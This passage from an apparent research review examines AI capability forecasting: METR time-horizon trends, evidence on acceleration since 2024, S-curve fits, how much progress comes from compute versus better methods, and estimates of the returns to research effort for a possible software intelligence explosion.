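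The next record came from Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from the corrected 293 minutes, the three trends predicted 6.3, 7.2 and 8.6 hours. METR estimated 12. But when it left out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what the 131-day trend predicts. (Most other systems' horizons changed by only 5–10%, so the starting point would barely move.)

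The difference came almost entirely from four research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised these four. The high scores therefore seem genuine, but they show how much a few tasks can change the result.

Easy tasks can also distort the estimated horizon. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its results, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real system occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Few tasks are long enough to correct this, and none takes more than 30 hours.

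The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Shallow curves therefore make a strong system's 50% horizon look longer and its 80% horizon look shorter. This may help explain why a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* found that Opus 4.6 stood out from the existing trend at 50% but lay close to it at 80%.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The three trends from Opus 4.5 reach 16 hours in late April, early July and late October 2026, so this result fits the fastest one best. But METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All three one-year forecasts, for November 2026, are above 16 hours, so METR will not be able to tell which was right unless it adds longer tasks.

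### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI has a second measure, the ECI, on which scores can still rise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, and that METR's horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. The earlier rate is less certain because Epoch AI had little good data from before 2023.

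In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a stricter test on data from 2023 onwards. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML V2. It fitted each curve to the earliest systems, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added the next system and repeated. This guards against curves that match the past closely but predict badly.

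On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. None of its smooth curves could bend downwards, so the test was better at finding acceleration than at finding a slowdown.

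Epoch AI now estimates that the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The December 2025 edition of its *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18, which includes the newer estimate. On this scale, progress sped up once and has since continued at a steady rate.

The best ECI score also jumped slightly when reasoning models arrived. It was 130 in June 2024, and at 6 points a year it would have reached about 131.4 by mid-September. OpenAI's o1-mini then scored 136.6, about 5 points above that trend. By the definition used here, this would be a discontinuity of roughly ten months of progress at the old rate, though the interval around o1-mini's score allows anything from three months to thirteen.

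Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the faster pace, though the timing doesn't match perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a fit in which METR's trend speeds up in February or March 2024, half a year before OpenAI released o1-preview. Several systems that don't reason before answering are also on the faster trend. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for producing answers.

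On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, but the test might have missed a break because there were so few results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also warns against generalising from the other three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

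### Why early data say little about a ceiling

All these trends could still level off. An S-curve with a ceiling has this formula:

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling and k sets the early growth rate. The date t₀ is the *inflection point*, when h reaches half the ceiling and its growth in hours per year starts to fall. Long before t₀, the formula is close to the exponential h = L·e^(−kt₀)·e^(kt). We can therefore estimate the product L·e^(−kt₀) from early data, but not L and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the product unchanged. If the horizon doubles every four months, a ceiling of 100 hours and one of 6,400 hours have inflection points only two years apart, and their early curves look the same.

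The table shows how far an S-curve has fallen below the exponential that it resembles at the start:

| Where the exponential has reached | S-curve is lower by |
|---|---|
| 1% of the ceiling | 1% |
| 10% of the ceiling | 9% |
| 50% of the ceiling | 33% |
| 100% of the ceiling | 50% |

The last row shows the inflection point, where the S-curve is at half the exponential's value. METR's interval for a single system often extends a factor of two in each direction, so even there one result would not be enough to reliably tell the two curves apart. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, comes to a similar conclusion.

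### The Wharton forecast

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by three University of Pennsylvania researchers, fits an S-curve to METR's data on 15 record-setting systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed, whereas METR's own S-curve had put it far in the future.

One likely reason for the disagreement is that they fitted the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. A 20% error is 24 minutes on a two-hour horizon but less than a minute on a four-minute one. After squaring, the first error counts 900 times as much as the second, so the last few systems determine most of the S-curve's shape. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally. METR's exponential explained 98% of the variation on that scale, but this is weak evidence against a recent bend.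 A line through data that run from seconds to hours can fit closely even if the slope changes near the end.

The paper also gives a reason to expect levelling off. It treats capability as the quality of the underlying language model multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. When one technology levels off, the next can take over, so the product can look exponential for years. Growth stops after the last S-curve flattens unless someone makes another breakthrough. This version of the forecast puts the inflection point for the underlying models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

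Ge and colleagues make modest claims for these fits. They tested them on the same data they fitted them to, and their two-part model has more parameters than METR's. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, but they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

The simple S-curve soon failed. Its inflection point, in June 2025, falls between o3, which had a horizon of 94 minutes on METR's old tasks, and GPT-5, which had 138 minutes. An S-curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be roughly three to four and a half hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks, slightly above that range, but the paper leaves that model out. Later in February 2026, METR published its result for Opus 4.6, and the corrected figure is 12 hours. The new task suite raised the estimates for recent systems, but by far too little to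 explain the gap. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the forecast first in a "hall of fame" of S-curves that people saw too early.

The two-part model's forecast was also too low. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes at METR's rate of one doubling every seven months gives about six and a half hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had passed that in February even on the private tasks alone. METR's current tasks are too short to show whether growth slowed after July.

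### Every exponential ends, but when?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that all exponential growth eventually stops, but objects to assuming that the end must be near. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates were about to level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about solar power, which kept growing after each forecast of a slowdown. But some trends do end. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, each with its own S-curve, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

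The essay recommends Lindy's law to someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The essay dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so the median forecast is that the trend lasts seven more years. With the simplest distribution that fits the rule, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%.

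This answer depends on the date from which the trend is counted. The essay says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which was in 2024 according to Epoch AI's evidence. The faster pace has therefore lasted only about two years, and the same formula gives an even chance that it ends within the next two. The rule doesn't distinguish between a slowdown and a further acceleration, since either would end the present trend.

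According to the essay, Lindy's law is a last resort for when nobody understands the process. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can predict, long before the curve bends, when cases will level off. The equivalent for AI is to work out how much of the past trend came from adding computing power and how much from better methods, and how long each can continue.

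## How much of the progress comes from computing power, and how much from better methods?

To divide past progress between computing power and better methods, researchers have to estimate things nobody observed, such as how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with the compute of 2023. Most work on the question starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Later estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

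### Efficiency as a function of the date

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 language models from a dataset covering 2012 to 2023. For each model, they needed the publication date, the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), the amount of training text, and the loss on one of three standard collections of text. They studied only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out post-training, which covers later improvements such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason at length.

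They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.
- A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data.

A larger model has a smaller second term, and more text makes the third term smaller. To bring in better methods, the researchers replaced N and D with effective values that grow with the publication date Y:

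N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. The equation treats a model from a later year as if it were larger and trained on more text than it actually was.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of training data, so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In terms of doubling times, 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where C stands for compute. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

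The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, better methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This rate multiplies effective compute by about 2.7 each year, a figure later authors usually round to 3.

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounted for a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute.

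The researchers also divided the fall in prediction error itself among the factors behind it. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors are added, so they averaged over all the orders, a method known as Shapley values. By this measure, larger models and more data account for 60–95% of the improvement, depending on which two models are compared. The figure is about 93% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

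There are several reasons to doubt the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in the data shows a gain close to that large. As with the chess programs, compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, which Ho has since called clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter. If developers with less compute tended to have better methods, the fit would underestimate the benefit of compute and overestimate how much methods improve each year. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

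The equation also assumes that better methods shift the whole curve without making it steeper. Versions in which α and β changed over time predicted the left-out models almost as well, so there was not enough evidence to tell whether this assumption was right.

### Testing the methods directly

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one.

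They tested five features of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training) and the way the model keeps track of word order. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together gives a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced after 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

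Even including generous estimates from other studies for better data and for two innovations the researchers did not test, the total came to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000.

To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. For both, the loss above a floor of 1.9 followed a power law in compute, but the exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Transformers therefore gain more from added compute, and their advantage grows with scale. By contrast, a transformer with the features of 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as a modern one.

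A change in how developers split compute between model size and training data also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes perform about the same for training runs of around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the 2022 recipe has a growing advantage in larger runs.

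Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to the compute levels of 2023, about 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| From the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. (The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave 91% at 2025 compute levels, according to its announcement, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.) A factor of 6.5 in the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained. But Gundlach and colleagues measure that gain from 2012, while the original calculation starts in 2014. If the compute requirement halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be about 90,000-fold, and the unexplained factor would be nearly 30.

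The exact figures are uncertain because the largest experiments used around 10¹⁸ FLOP, about ten thousand times less compute than in the forecast. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case. The finding that a few such changes produce most of the gain is therefore better supported than the total of 3,360, though both rest on one group's small-scale experiments.

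### Efficiency at what scale?

With the exponents above, each tenfold rise in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. The published fits imply roughly these gains:

| Compute used to train the LSTM | Times less compute a transformer needs |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 26 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 94 |
| 10²² FLOP | 340 |

All four rows compare transformers with LSTMs, but transformers are 26 times as efficient at only one scale. Efficiency can therefore seem to improve when methods do not. If a developer switched to transformers when training runs used 10¹⁸ FLOP, then changed only the amount of compute, the advantage over LSTMs would rise from 26 times to 340 times by the time training runs reached 10²² FLOP. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency would have doubled almost four times.

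Steven Byrnes uses a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to argue that the eight-month halving time comes mostly from the way the 2024 study measured progress. His argument probably goes too far. Developers did gain that efficiency when they scaled up, and they could not have gained it with LSTMs, but they would have gained much less of it if compute had stayed the same.

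Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quantifies the difference using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Efficiency rose about 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold for a training run fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought converts these into doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress at that scale was much slower in other years.

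The measured rate of progress also depends on the comparison model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs of the same scale, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always exactly twice as efficient. Forethought disputes this constant factor of two, citing studies in which the benefit of a mixture of experts also rises with compute. In that case the growth rate relative to ordinary transformers would not be zero, but the rate would still depend on the comparison model.

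A related problem affects image recognition, where *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the measured pace of progress could vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy researchers chose as the target. New methods look less valuable when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. To reach a hard target, old methods may need an enormous amount more, if they can reach it at all.

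A statement that efficiency doubled therefore needs to include a compute level (or a performance level) and a method to compare against. But some innovations give nearly the same gain at every scale, so a single multiplier is enough to describe them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range and has helped models of all sizes.

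### Catching up and moving the frontier

Everything so far concerns loss, but most people care more about what models can do. The 2025 study by Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated efficiency from the capability scores that they derived from benchmarks. They used this equation:

capability = k·log(compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data, and k is the gain in capability from each tenfold increase in compute. They estimated k from 12 Llama models, because models within one family use similar methods, and then calculated b for each of the other models.

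The result depends heavily on k. To illustrate with invented values, suppose b rises 0.4 units a year. If k is 0.5, that rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.8, or about 6, each year. If k is 0.3, it is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 21 each year. The study's main estimate was 6 times a year, with intervals for different model families running from 2 to 50. An alternative calculation gave 20.

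MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a more direct method. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of several score levels on a combined index of ten benchmarks, the study found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. It then fitted a line through these models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

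This measures *catch-up progress*, or how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. *Frontier progress* is how quickly better methods would improve the best systems if compute stayed the same. Catch-up progress can be much faster because later developers know the goal is achievable and can often learn from the first model.

One way to learn from an existing model is *distillation*, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute. But that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of performance without showing how to reach a higher one. Catch-up progress is therefore mainly useful for estimating how fast capabilities spread,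 and frontier progress for estimating how fast the best systems improve.

MIRI's individual results range from 2 times a year at one level to about 30,000 times a year at another. The line for the second level starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute by MIRI's estimates, and methods cannot have improved that much in a week.

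Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the benchmark paper with Ho, objected in a discussion of the post that such a wide range showed the method was unreliable. He also suspected that Grok 3 and one other wasteful model were responsible for the result. The post's author removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and Shah withdrew that part of his objection. He still expected the method to overestimate progress, because newer developers may tune their models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models use more compute when they answer. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

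By then the disagreement was fairly small. The post's author predicted that within a year of September 2025, a developer would match one DeepSeek model's score with about a twentieth of its training compute. Shah, taking the same data at face value, predicted about a thirteenth. The median is the more useful of MIRI's two figures because a few extreme levels have little effect on it.

### Prices and training contests

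*The Price of Progress*, a study of prices by Gundlach and a different group of co-authors, also arrives at a rate of about 3 times a year. According to the MIRI post, they found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After they restricted the data to openly available models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and removed the effect of falling hardware costs, the factor was about 3.

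This is the cost of running a model, whereas the 2024 study measured the compute needed to train one. A developer can make answers cheaper by training a small model for longer, so running costs can fall while training costs rise. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. The matching figures therefore do not confirm each other.

Contests to train a model as fast as possible keep many more conditions fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on the same text using eight identical chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) combines the contest results with the record since GPT-2 in 2019 and finds that efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Adding a rough estimate for better data and better use of it raises that factor to about 2.2. The contest may exaggerate progress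 in some ways, since its founder expects that some of the tricks won't work in larger models. But it also misses any method that helps only at large scale.

The estimates look less contradictory alongside what they measure:

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What can improve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speedrun | Loss, training text, model size and chips | Training methods | 1.6 times |
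| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss and training text | Training methods, as compute grows | 2.1 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | Pre-training methods and data | 2.7 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score and hardware prices | Cost of running open models | 3 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark-based capability score | Methods, data and some post-training | 6 times |
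| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Score on a ten-benchmark index | All of these, plus distillation and longer reasoning | 16 to 60 times |

The rate tends to be higher when researchers hold fewer factors constant. This comparison is rough because the studies also differ in date and model size.

### Data, distillation and post-training

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages. Now they filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and generate more text with other models.

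Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models with different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

The combined gain was only about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, which overstates their joint effect, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

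The results may not carry over to the largest models. A small model can store little of its training text, so it benefits more from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until using all the data worked best. Patel and Han also point out that many newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models can't measure.

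Gundlach says that GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text many times, and that part of the gain people attribute to better data comes from avoiding that repetition. He guesses that better text, with the amount held fixed, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4 since 2019. Even a factor of 10 over seven years is only about 1.4 times a year, which would raise the speedrun's 1.6 to 2.2, well short of 16.

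Better data probably improves benchmark scores more than it improves loss, because developers can choose training text that resembles the benchmark questions. Data could therefore explain more of the difference between the loss-based and benchmark-based estimates than these experiments suggest, but nobody has measured how much more.

Post-training could explain a larger part. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. Spread over the roughly two and a half years that MIRI's data cover, a tenfold gain would multiply the yearly rate by 2.5, raising it from 3 times a year to 7 or 8, close to the main estimate from benchmark scores. But the gain came partly from using more compute on each answer, and it happened only once, so another year of equally fast progress would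 need another improvement of similar size.

MIRI's median of 16 is still about twice the 7 or 8. Distillation is an obvious candidate for explaining the gap. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models but, according to the MIRI post, got similar results when they included them. This is only weak evidence against distillation, since developers often do not disclose it. Some of the gap may also come from errors in the compute figures. MIRI's method picks the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level, so it tends to pick models whose compute was underestimated.

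Post-training, data and distillation can therefore plausibly explain most of the gap between 3 and 16 times a year, but researchers haven't measured any of them well enough to say how much each contributes. The average of 60 is probably due more to a few unusual models. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

### Dividing the credit

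Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1 times a year. Combined with different rates of efficiency growth, this gives very different shares of the growth in effective compute:

| Efficiency growth per year | Share from training compute |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 75% |
| 3 times | 56% |
| 10 times | 38% |

Compute contributed somewhat more than methods and data to reductions in loss, where the evidence is best. Methods and data may have contributed more to benchmark gains in recent years, especially if one counts post-training. MIRI's figures don't belong in this calculation because they measure catching up.

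Some methods help more at larger scales, so any division of progress between computing power and better methods is partly arbitrary. The transformer's advantage was 26-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 340-fold at 10²² FLOP. The additional factor of 13 required both the transformer and ten thousand times more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' equation attributes that factor to the passing years, and so to better methods, but one could equally attribute it to compute.

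The choice affects forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing. If efficiency improves with time, as in the 2024 equation, it would keep rising about threefold a year. If most of the gain came from applying a few methods at ever larger scale, its growth would slow unless researchers found new methods that worked at the existing scale.

The past year suggests that a slowdown would not stop progress entirely. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving even though training compute grew little, which he attributes mainly to better data. Forethought adds that methods yet to be found at today's scale may be more or less valuable than those found with much smaller models, so the past rate at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to their value.

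This uncertainty also affects estimates of the returns to research effort, which researchers calculate by dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research input.

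## What are the returns to research effort, and how are they estimated?

The *returns to research effort*, written r, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Doubling that input makes methods four times as efficient if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5. Forecasters mostly want to know whether r is above 1, because that helps determine whether AI systems doing the research could keep speeding up their own progress. The published estimates for AI and other software fall on both sides of 1.

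### The law of motion

Researchers usually estimate r with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth across a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- R is research input, the amount of research work per unit of time.
- δ is a constant that depends on the units.
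- λ sets how much progress speeds up when more people work at once.
- β sets how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises.

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

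g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If research input stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. With β = 1, a field improving 40% a year slows to 20% a year once its efficiency has doubled. With β = 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever. A negative β would mean each discovery makes later ones so much easier that growth speeds up.

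Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two reasons to expect a positive β in AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and training data, and they can't make either discovery again.

With R fixed, the law of motion is the equation for explosive growth, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where B = −β. Therefore, if β is positive, steady exponential progress requires R to keep growing.

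### Calculating r from two growth rates

Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ·ln R − β·ln A

The next step is to ask how each term changes over time. The yearly change in ln R is the growth rate of research input, g_R, and the yearly change in ln A is g_A. So the yearly change in ln g_A is λ·g_R − β·g_A. If efficiency has been growing at a constant rate, that change is zero, which means β·g_A = λ·g_R. Rearranging gives:

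r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

In other words, research input has been growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 2. Each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate to a quarter, so a field needs four times as many researchers to keep up the pace. Two doublings of research input have bought one doubling of efficiency, and r is 0.5. (When research input grows exponentially, the running total grows at the same rate, so it doesn't matter here whether one counts yearly or cumulative research.)

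The growth rates are in *log points*, the yearly change in the natural logarithm. A doubling is 0.69 log points. The 2012–2023 study of language models estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months. At that rate, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, or 1.04 log points. Tadepalli puts the growth of staff at leading AI companies at 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an r of about 1.2.

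The study's interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months:

| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency growth (log points a year) | r |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.66 | 1.9 |
| 8 months | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 14 months | 0.59 | 0.7 |

A conference version of the same study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives a wider interval of around 2 to 22 months, which would widen the range for r to between 0.4 and 4.8. None of these figures accounts for uncertainty about growth in research input.

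The two growth rates also come from different periods. The efficiency figure covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figure starts in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI companies began hiring much faster. If research input grew more slowly before then, which seems likely, the calculation divides by too large a number and r should be higher.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence for a positive β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues compared research input with results in several fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

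For the US economy as a whole, A is total factor productivity, which measures how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. From 1948 to 2014 it grew 1.41% a year while research input grew 5.15% a year, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and his colleagues used a more elaborate method and, assuming that λ is 1, found a β of about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. With that β, each time productivity doubles, the economy needs nearly nine times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

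*Estimating Idea Production* fits the law of motion to the same data without assuming a value for λ, and estimates r at about 0.25. The separate estimates of λ (1.33, standard error 0.8) and β (5.42, standard error 2.5) are much less certain. Productivity and research input rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart.

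The same analysis could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. Research could still matter, because the measure of research input may be a bad one. Bloom and his colleagues calculated it by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. But anyone who trusts the 0.32 figure needs some other reason to believe that this input drives productivity.

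*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several other studies that estimate the exponents from patents and similar records. Their estimates of the exponent on research input range from 0.1 to 0.85, mostly below 0.5. Their estimates of the exponent on existing ideas, the counterpart of 1 − β, range from 0.02 to 1.44, where a value above 1 would mean that ideas were getting easier to find. These studies are better evidence for the stepping-on-toes effect than for how quickly ideas run out.

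### Published estimates for software

Software seems to have much higher returns than the economy as a whole. The table gives the main estimates:

| Estimate | Field | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
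| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chess has by far the best data. The developers of Stockfish estimate how many Elo points each update gains, and the study converted these gains into the equivalent amount of extra computing time. Because r, like B, depends on the scale, using Elo points directly would have made the returns look far lower. The study measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports the result as 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and describes it as weak evidence against runaway progress in AI. Tadepalli calculated the interval in the table from that standard error.

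A test is an experiment that takes computing time, so the chess estimate includes some of the compute that a count of researchers would leave out. This makes the estimate hard to compare with those based on people or papers.

The other fields have no such record of progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth for each field, which they compared with the number of published papers. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values for the parameters and narrows it using the data. With one average growth rate and several unknown parameters, the starting range still strongly influences the estimate, and they could not check how well the equation fits.

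Epoch AI had earlier used the same approach with counts of authors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports its median estimates as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming. Epoch AI gave more weight to its chess result, the lowest of the five, because the chess data were much better.

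Davidson and Houlden's estimate, from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), is also based on computer vision. The three estimates for that field, 1.2, 1.26 and 1.4, are close, but they are not independent evidence because they describe the same history.

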